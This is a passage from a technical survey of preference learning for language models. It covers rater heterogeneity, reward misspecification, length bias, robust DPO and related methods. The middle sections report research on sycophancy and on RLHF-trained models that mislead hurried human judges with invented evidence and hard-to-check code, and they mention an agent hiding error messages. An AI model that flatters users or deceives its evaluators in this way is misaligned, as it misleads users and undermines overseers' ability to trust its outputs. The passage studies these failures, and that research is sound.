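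Distributional models did better but were still weak, scoring between 0.55 and 0.65. The normal-distribution version with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss predicted raters' choices with only 53% accuracy on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues' revised version matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and also detected some disagreement. It learns from ties and from how strongly raters prefer an answer, and it allows the rewards of two similar answers to be correlated.

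### Identifying types of rater

A more ambitious goal is to find hidden groups of raters and learn a reward for each. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that this is impossible in general if each rater makes only one choice between two answers. For example, if half the raters have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half, every pair splits 50-50, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

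Choices among three answers can distinguish these cases. Suppose answers X, Y and Z have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half of raters and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. With b = 1, X and Z each get 44% of the choices and Y gets 12%. If nobody had a preference, each would get a third. Y is chosen less often because it is nobody's favorite, and pairwise comparisons cannot show this pattern.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an older result from economics to show that, with unlimited raters, developers can recover the whole distribution of preferences even if each rater chooses only once, from three or more answers. The result assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough between answers, and that the answers shown do not depend on the rater's type. Developers must also fit a model that allows for different types of rater, because the standard fit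 can go wrong on longer lists of answers.

Developers can also collect more data from each rater. Many varied pairwise choices can identify one person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of types across all raters. Asking a rater about the same pair again shows only how much of the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers also need a "no preference" option to find out how many raters have no preference.

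Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated raters, each with one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each rater chose once among short descriptions of behavior. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating the probability that each rater belongs to each type and training a language model for each type on labels weighted by those probabilities. With three options, the best model's accuracy was 58% for each of the opposite types, compared with 52% and 55% with two. For the third type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% with two options to 63% with three. Models trained on a large amount of data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the accuracy lost by pooling raters.

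### Bounds on lost welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model it produces, so a distortion of 2 means the model achieves half of what was possible. They assume that every rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters follow the Boltzmann formula with the same b.

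If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

even with unlimited raters and no KL penalty. This is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.5 at b = 5, where a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The bound rises with b because consistent raters reveal less about how strongly they feel. When b is low, the chance of picking an answer is nearly proportional to its lead, so averaging votes comes close to averaging utilities.

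| Method | Worst case without a KL limit | Worst case with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| Nash learning | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about b and a multiple of b² | At least exponential in b |

The entries describe how distortion grows when b is large. With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues compare each model with the best one that stays equally close to the reference model. RLHF and DPO can then have unlimited distortion even at a fixed b if the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other. Nash learning, which trains on win rates without first reducing them to a single reward, keeps its guarantee no matter how developers choose the pairs. These results are worst cases over all possible groups of raters, so they do not show how much average utility the methods lose with typical preference data.

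## How a wrong model of the rater distorts the learned reward

The bounds on lost welfare assume that every rater follows the Boltzmann formula. If raters choose by another rule, the learned reward can be wrong even when all the labels come from one person. Suppose a detailed answer has benefits worth 3 and faults worth 2, while a bland answer has neither and is worth 0. The detailed answer is better by 1, but a loss-averse rater with λ = 2.25 values it at 3 − 2.25 × 2 = −1.5. If the rater applies the Boltzmann formula with b = 1 to these values, they pick the detailed answer 18% of the time, compared with 73% for the undistorted values.

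A Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly by giving the bland answer a reward 1.5 higher than the detailed one. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model favors the bland answer by about 3.3 million to 1, when it should favor the detailed one by 22,000 to 1. More labels from this rater only make the wrong estimate more precise. Testing on new choices doesn't reveal the problem either, because the reward model correctly predicts 82% of them, the highest rate possible for this rater.

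The example assumes that the extra weight on faults is a mistake. Someone asking about drug doses might, on reflection, want faults to count more than twice as much as benefits. For that person, −1.5 is the true reward, and training has worked as intended.

### Scale, trade-offs and order

How much harm a distortion does depends on which other answers the model could write. Suppose it could also write a cautious answer with benefits of 1 and faults of 0.25, for a true value of 0.75. The table shows the effect of training with β = 0.1 if the reference model gives all three answers equal probability. Before training, the average true value of an answer is 0.58.

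| Rater | Learned reward (bland, cautious, detailed) | What the trained model writes | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, b = 1 | 0, 0.75, 1 | 92% detailed, 8% cautious | 0.98 |
| Undistorted, b = 0.5 | 0, 0.38, 0.5 | 77% detailed, 22% cautious | 0.94 |
| Faults count 2.25 times | 0, 0.44, −1.5 | 99% cautious | 0.74 |
| Faults count 5 times | 0, −0.25, −7 | 92% bland, 8% cautious | 0.06 |

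Halving b changes only the scale of the reward, and the developer can undo this by halving β if b is the same for every question.

A reward that counts each fault 2.25 times still treats benefits as good and faults as bad, but it trades them off at the wrong rate. It ranks two answers correctly when one is at least as good as the other on every quality. It can reverse their order when each is better on a different quality, as with the detailed and bland answers. Training still helps here, because the cautious answer is better than what the model wrote before, but stronger optimization can raise the average true value only to 0.75, not to 1.

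When faults count 5 times as much, the order of all three answers reverses, and training makes the model worse than it was at the start. Lowering β now makes it worse still, pushing the average true value toward 0. The bias is the same kind as before but stronger, so how much harm a distorted trade-off does depends on its size and on the answers available.

The most distorted rater picks the bland answer over the detailed one 99.9% of the time, which makes their choices the easiest to predict. A reward model is therefore more accurate on this pair than it would be for an undistorted rater, so high accuracy can mean that raters share a strong bias.

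### When small errors ruin inference

The loss-averse rater behaves very differently from the rater that Bradley-Terry assumes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether much smaller errors in the human model also distort the learned reward. They studied learning from demonstrations, in which an algorithm finds the reward that makes a person's observed actions most probable. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behavior, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

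One negative result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation. The recorded actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

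The construction works because the likelihood depends only on the actions in the data. The hypothetical person behaves as the model predicts, except that they are much more likely to choose angles within a tiny distance of the recorded ones. These ranges are so narrow that the KL divergence hardly changes, but they contain every action the algorithm learns from. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to match one particular data set.

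Their positive result rules such cases out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Under that condition, and if a single reward fits the data best,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between real and assumed behavior.

Improving the human model therefore lowers the worst possible error in the learned reward. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the bound on the error itself requires reducing the KL divergence to a quarter of its value.

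The condition requires the log-probability of an observed action, as a function of a reward parameter, to curve downward everywhere with a curvature of at least c, so it has only one peak. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up is then consistent with two separate ranges of the parameter.

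The bound also weakens when the curve is nearly flat. In the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is the probability of choosing A times the probability of choosing B. It is 0.25 when raters split evenly and about 0.01 when 99% agree, so small errors in the choice model can matter much more for pairs on which raters nearly all agree. The loss-averse rater is consistent with the bound because the assumed model is far off, predicting 73% instead of 18%.

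Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of specific biases, but these bounds can be too loose to use. One covers people who undervalue the future, modeled as a wrong discount rate (the weight on a reward that arrives one step later). If there are five actions, rewards go up to 3, and the person's discount rate is 0.97 but the algorithm assumes 0.98, the upper bound on the KL divergence is 500. For comparison, always taking the same one of five actions has a KL divergence of only 1.6 from choosing at random.

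The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the algorithm had to infer where the pad was. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumes expert flying can mistake a failed approach for a different goal. The researchers blended a model of near-optimal flying with one trained to imitate the ten players. As they increased the share of imitation, the error in the inferred location fell, with no sign that a small modeling error caused a large reward error. But the researchers could train the imitation model because they knew where each pad was, and developers have no comparable record of what raters truly value.

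### Errors that inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the human model do no harm. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard if the person takes the best actions most often in every situation and takes every other action at least occasionally, even if their errors don't follow the exponential formula. To meet the stronger standard, the algorithm can be wrong only about b, which affects the scale of the reward. An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no errors under either standard. The loss-averse rater fails even the weaker standard's condition, because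 they choose the better answer only 18% of the time.

Neither standard allows for a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what each action leads to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct reward, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that it may not. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the algorithm can infer a reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, which means the two are almost unrelated.

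The reason is that some rewards cancel out. Suppose a person gets a bonus of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts as 990 and cancels the bonus. The person behaves as if neither existed, so their behavior can't show whether the true reward includes them. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, and entering the room becomes worth 10. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together increases this difference without limit.

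Skalse and Abate also prove that, under Boltzmann rationality, arbitrarily small changes in behavior can produce nearly the largest possible error in the learned reward. For example, a rater choosing between A and B picks A 50.5% of the time if A's reward is higher by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if B's is higher by 0.02. A change of one percentage point in the rater's choices therefore reverses the order of the two rewards.

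This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' bound because the two papers measure reward error differently. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which Skalse and Abate criticize because it counts gaps of 0.02 and −0.02 as very close, though they favor opposite options, and gaps of 1 and 100 as far apart, though both favor the same option. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. For example, adding the bonus and charge leaves the fit unchanged, so the best-fitting reward isn't unique and strong log-concavity fails as well.

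For alignment, a measure based on order is more relevant, since training uses the reward to choose between policies. But Skalse and Abate analyze the worst case over all mathematically possible rewards, including ones with enormous bonuses that cancel out. They acknowledge that limiting the algorithm to plausible rewards could remove some of these cases, as long as the true reward is still among those it considers.

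### Biases that reveal more than rationality

A bias does not always make a person's values harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including shortsightedness, optimism, overconfidence in their control over events, and a version of prospect theory. These people acted in small random environments with 64 possible rewards, and an algorithm that knew the exact bias calculated the probability of each reward.

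For every bias except the one based on prospect theory, at least one strength of bias made behavior more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behavior. Biased people may act differently depending on what they want in situations where rational people would often act the same way. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. The algorithm gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which raised the typical probability of the true reward to about 50%.

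Random errors can be informative too. A Boltzmann rater's error rate shows how much better one answer is than the other, which can't be learned from the choices of a perfectly rational rater, who always picks the better answer.

These advantages depend on knowing the bias. When the algorithm modeled biased behavior as Boltzmann noise, its conclusions were often worse than its prior. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't consider a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes only random errors treats this choice as evidence that the larger reward is worth little more than the small one.

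In many cases, the algorithm did better than under the Boltzmann assumption even when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of shortsightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount rate. Chan and colleagues argue from this that biases are worth modeling even imperfectly. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulations, and in the main experiments the true reward was always among the few candidates the algorithm considered. Loss aversion, which alignment researchers have borrowed most directly, was the only bias that never helped.

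### From demonstrations to comparisons

The results of Hong, Skalse, Chan and their co-authors all concern demonstrations. Comparing two complete answers is simpler because the rater has no later steps to discount and no consequences of actions to predict. Errors in the discount rate therefore matter when raters judge robot clips or an AI agent's unfinished work, but not when they compare two finished answers.

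The weaker condition for demonstrations, that people take the best action most often, is not enough for comparisons. In the earlier Borda count example, most raters preferred A to B, but the pooled fit ranked B first.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a bound specifically for comparisons. Suppose developers want to know whether a Bradley-Terry reward favors one group of answers over another. Let ε be the average difference between the raters' choice probabilities and the fitted ones on pairs with one answer from each group, and let all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The misfit can then lower the average reward gap by at most

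ε / (δ(1 − δ))

relative to the raters' average log-odds. A misfit of 2 percentage points can lower the gap by up to 0.22 if no pair is more lopsided than 90 to 10, but by up to 2.0 if some pairs reach 99 to 1.

This ε measures how poorly the reward model fits the raters' choices, and excludes any difference between those choices and the raters' values. For the loss-averse rater, ε is zero even though the learned order is wrong.

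### Length and confidence

The simplest rater bias in language model training is a preference for longer answers. Suppose that when one of two equally good answers is 100 words longer, raters choose it 52.5% of the time. The learned reward gap is only 0.1, but if the reward keeps rising at that rate, a model trained with β = 0.1 favors an answer with 500 extra words by 148 to 1. Length has no natural limit, so optimization can produce answers far longer than those raters compared.

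*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Singhal and co-authors in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality. It also cites work by Kabir and by Hosking, each with co-authors, as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are wordy or assertive.

Longer answers can contain more useful information, so preferring them is not always a bias. But not all raters prefer them, and length and level of detail were the most common reasons that raters disagreed in *Diverging Preferences*. A reward that treats length as valuable for everyone misjudges the trade-off between detail and brevity for people who want short answers.

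A confident tone is harder to judge because it is useful when the answer is right and harmful when it is wrong, and a rater who can't check the answer can't tell which case applies. Training on such raters' choices may therefore teach the model to sound certain whether or not it is correct.

### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model endorses what a user believes or implies even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data using 23 features, then uses a regression to find which features predict raters' choices. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. A reward model trained on human preferences also favored truthful answers, so it did not learn to reward only flattery.

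*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the most recent check on this explanation, compares preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's data, Arena votes and a data set called Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between data sets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An average over all prompts can therefore overstate the bias toward sycophancy, because it includes cases where the user was right.

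Sycophancy remains common in widely used models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families from 2025, in which a user simply stating an opinion led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. The tests don't measure how much of this sycophancy came from raters.

### How optimization amplifies a small bias

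Shapira and colleagues work out how training turns a slight bias in the reward into a large change in behavior. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. From the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers),

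where the reference model's probabilities determine both averages.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every such pair. The reward gap is then 0.20. If the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 23% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 0.05. The effect is much smaller if the reference model almost never agrees. If it agrees 0.1% of the time, training with β = 0.1 raises the rate only to about 0.7%.

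Agreement can win a majority of votes and still get a lower average reward than correction, because Bradley-Terry averages log-odds. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, where it is dangerous. The average log-odds are −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher reward on average. Weak optimization then makes agreement rarer, but strong optimization can make it more common, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of e^(r/β).

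Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more sycophancy on these questions and less on the rest. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

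This is good evidence that reward models can drive sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. It does not show that human raters caused the reward gap in each case, because Shapira and colleagues did not examine the labels used to train the reward models. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from explicit instructions, so they may be more clear-cut than a model's usual answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Arena, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt.

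Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that this is true even if the raters' errors are statistically independent, as long as those errors tend in the same direction. They also cite Gao and co-authors, who found that optimizing against an imperfect learned reward can eventually lower true performance, and Rafailov and co-authors, who found similar problems in methods with no separate reward model.

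### Raters who become easier to mislead

Optimization can also change how accurate raters are. Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with checkable answers. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

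The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning. For the passages, the researchers tried one reward learned from Arena votes and another learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. The reward for programming was whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitates how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judging errors before | Judging errors after |
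|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. On passages where the model was wrong both before and after training on Arena votes, people accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% afterwards. With the reward based on judgments of arguments, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

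The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that contained subtle causal errors. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. These answers scored well under rewards that imitated hurried judges, though nobody had instructed the models to mislead.

A choice model with one fixed error rate can't represent this effect. If raters catch most errors in the original model's answers, developers may conclude that the labels are reliable, but training then selects for the errors that raters don't catch. Training likewise favors whatever raters overestimate, as in the example of the agent that hides error messages.

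The experiment used small models that are now several years old, and the judges had strict time limits. In programming, the reward only simulated human judgment, although its correlation with the students' verdicts (0.59) was close to the students' correlation with each other (0.63). Judges with more time or better tools would probably catch more errors, but stronger models may make errors that are harder to catch. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers from the models' internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

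## Whether rater bias can be corrected from choices

If developers knew exactly how raters go wrong, they could build the errors into the choice model and recover the right reward. Usually they don't know, so they would have to learn raters' biases and values from the same choices. Suppose a rater picks the shorter of two answers 80% of the time. Very different explanations fit equally well:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | Predicted share choosing the shorter answer |
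|---|---|---|
| The shorter answer, by 1.39 | Boltzmann formula with b = 1 | 80% |
| Both answers equally | The same, but laziness adds 1.39 to the shorter answer | 80% |
| The longer answer, by 1 | The same, but laziness adds 2.39 to the shorter answer | 80% |
| The longer answer, by 1.39 | Boltzmann formula with b = −1, which favors the worse answer | 80% |

The trained model should write briefly if the first explanation is correct, and at length if either of the last two is. Collecting more labels makes the 80% figure more precise but doesn't help to choose between the explanations.

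### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behavior, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume an algorithm already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to split that behavior into a planner and a reward.

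Behavior alone cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behavior observed. An AI system that acts on a guess about the reward could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, it will fall short of the best policy under some possible reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones if simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations are then about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and their planner is a list of what they do. In another, the person wants only to do whatever they do, and does it perfectly. A programmer can turn any explanation of the behavior into either of these by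 adding a few lines of code that run the explanation to get the behavior and then attach a trivial planner or reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than these two. It also takes very little code to reverse the sign of both the true reward and the true planner, which gives an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want and always plans badly, as in the last row of the table.

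The third step is that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this step, preferring simpler explanations would at best rank the reasonable explanation about equal to the absurd ones.

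They conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. Observation alone can't supply these. Simplicity depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol. This wouldn't remove the need for normative assumptions, because the designer would already have to know which explanation is reasonable.

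Even seeing a person's reasoning doesn't reveal what they want without further assumptions. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob is betting confidently. If she wants money and judges by the cards, she should call, because she will probably win. She should also call if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges by his confidence, because she will then expect to lose. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell these two explanations apart, but only by assuming they had correctly identified which thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

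The argument is sound, but it shows only that some assumption is necessary and leaves open whether a modest one would be enough. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions. The standard preference losses also make a normative assumption by treating every departure from the reward as logistic noise, which amounts to choosing the first row of the table.

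### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few assumptions are enough to learn people's biases from their behavior. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumed that the algorithm knows what the person wants in some tasks, so it can learn their biases from those tasks and apply them to others. The other version also assumed that people plan nearly optimally, so the researchers started with a network that planned optimally and then adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

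The simulated people moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of planner: one optimal, two that gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

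| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Boltzmann | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

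On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But for every person who made no random errors, an exact planner did better than either learned network, even when the person was biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. That conclusion holds only for people without random errors. The exact planner did badly on four of the six people who made them, so its overall average is lower than those of both learning methods.

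The results depended heavily on the added assumptions. Without the near-optimal start, the second version earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, which may reduce the imprecision but doesn't remove the need for assumptions.

Developers could measure how raters go wrong on questions with checkable answers, which would serve as the known rewards, and correct the raters' other labels accordingly. This works only if the same bias carries over, for example from judging arithmetic to judging advice. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may use different shortcuts in different tasks.

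### Correcting for random flips

Most practical corrections are less ambitious. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced, assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the answers contain. If L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss with w as the winner and l as the loser, the new loss is

((1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε).

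Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. For a single pair, it effectively replaces the observed vote share s with (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A, but 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2). A then gets 74% of the votes, and DPO learns a reward gap of 1.05. The correction turns 74% back into 90%, for a gap of 2.20. Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one, which reduces the gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

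The developer has to supply ε. If they set it too high, at 0.3 in this example, the corrected share is 110% and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The same happens to any pair with a single label, so training relies on limits on the model, or on opposing labels for similar pairs, to keep the gap finite. The lapse-rate formula that Christiano and co-authors used in 2017 avoids this problem with single labels because its loss can't fall below zero. It also recovers the gap of 2.20 if the rate is right.

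Correcting for flips also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, at a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO would with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

In one test, models learned to complete film reviews with a positive tone from preference labels, 40% of which had been flipped at random. Robust DPO earned an average reward of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data without adding any flips. Robust DPO improved the model's win rate by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for DPO. This result is weaker evidence about rater errors, because nobody knew the true flip rate. The researchers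 chose their assumed rate, ε = 0.1, by how well the trained model matched other labels from the same data set, which presumably contain the same errors.

### Biases that point one way

Suppose 60% of raters would choose an accurate answer, A, if they read carefully, but 30% of those raters choose B instead because it is longer. A then gets 42% of the votes, and 18% of the labels are wrong, all in favor of B. Correcting for random flips at a rate of ε = 0.18 lowers A's share to 37.5%, further from the true 60%. The learned reward gap between A and B goes from −0.32 to −0.51, when it should be +0.41.

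Correcting for random flips does not remove rater bias. Random flips pull each answer's share of the choices toward 50%, so the correction pushes it away from 50%. As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the correction does not change which answer has the majority. If bias has already given the wrong answer a majority, the correction makes the reward model more confident in that answer.

A developer who knew that 30% of A's supporters had switched could divide 42% by 0.7 and recover the 60% who preferred A. But the votes would look the same if raters had no bias and only 42% preferred A. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the information needed to tell these cases apart has to come from outside the choices. Letting a judge set b for each label and training raters in how to compare answers are two ways to supply such information.

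Tests with artificial biases show the same weakness. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which reweights preference pairs to resist flipped labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested it on Anthropic's data with labels flipped according to length to favor shorter answers. When at least 20% of labels were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. The performance of GAPO, the paper's own method, declined more gradually.

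*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated label flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Its method had the smallest error in estimating which features raters valued, but DPO's error was only slightly larger (0.591 compared with 0.566). When 40% of labels were flipped, no method recovered the true preference.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a more flexible model that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair of answers based on their content. The model can represent raters who make more mistakes on certain kinds of answer, but it still assumes that their real preferences follow Bradley-Terry. If raters systematically prefer long answers, a Bradley-Terry reward that includes length can explain their choices without any flips.

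### Leaving the link function unknown

Another approach keeps the labels but does not assume a logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the probability of choosing A over B is some increasing function of the difference in their rewards, and learns that function along with the policy.

The curve can be estimated along with the rewards because reward differences must add up. In the earlier example, which no logistic curve could fit, 70% of raters preferred A to B, 70% preferred B to C and 75% preferred A to C. If the curve can take other shapes, the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C can both be d, so the gap between A and C is 2d, and the curve can equal 70% at d and 75% at 2d. Given enough varied answers, such constraints determine the curve and the rewards up to a change of units. The units don't matter if the developer fixes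 the KL divergence from the reference model in advance instead of fixing β.

Kallus proposes three methods. One alternates between fitting an increasing curve to the choices and updating the language model. Another estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar predicted gaps, and is designed so that small errors in the curve have little effect. The third compares preference pairs with each other. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m₁ − m₂)), where m₁ and m₂ are the log-ratio margins by which the winners lead in two pairs. This method still uses a logistic curve, so it is only partly independent of the link.

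The experiments used simulated raters whose choice curves ranged from logistic to very different from logistic. On the least logistic curve, raters chose correctly 51% of the time at a reward gap of 0.5 and 94% of the time at a gap of 2. With 1,000 preference pairs and ten possible actions, DPO got worse as the curve became less logistic, while the second method performed best throughout. A small test on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using preferences supplied by a reward model, showed a similar pattern, except that the third method was the most stable. Kallus says this test should be read qualitatively.

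Like the other methods that allow any increasing curve, this one can't explain preference cycles or the misspelled recipe. It also can't correct a bias in what raters value. The loss-averse rater's choices already follow a logistic curve exactly, so the method would make no correction.

### Response times

A rater who decides quickly may have a stronger preference than one who hesitates. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version where the evidence at time t is

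E(t) = d × t + noise,

and d is the difference in reward. The person chooses A when E reaches a and B when it reaches −a. The probability of choosing A is then σ(2ad), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale, and the average decision time is a × tanh(ad)/d. With a = 1:

| Reward gap d | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
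| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

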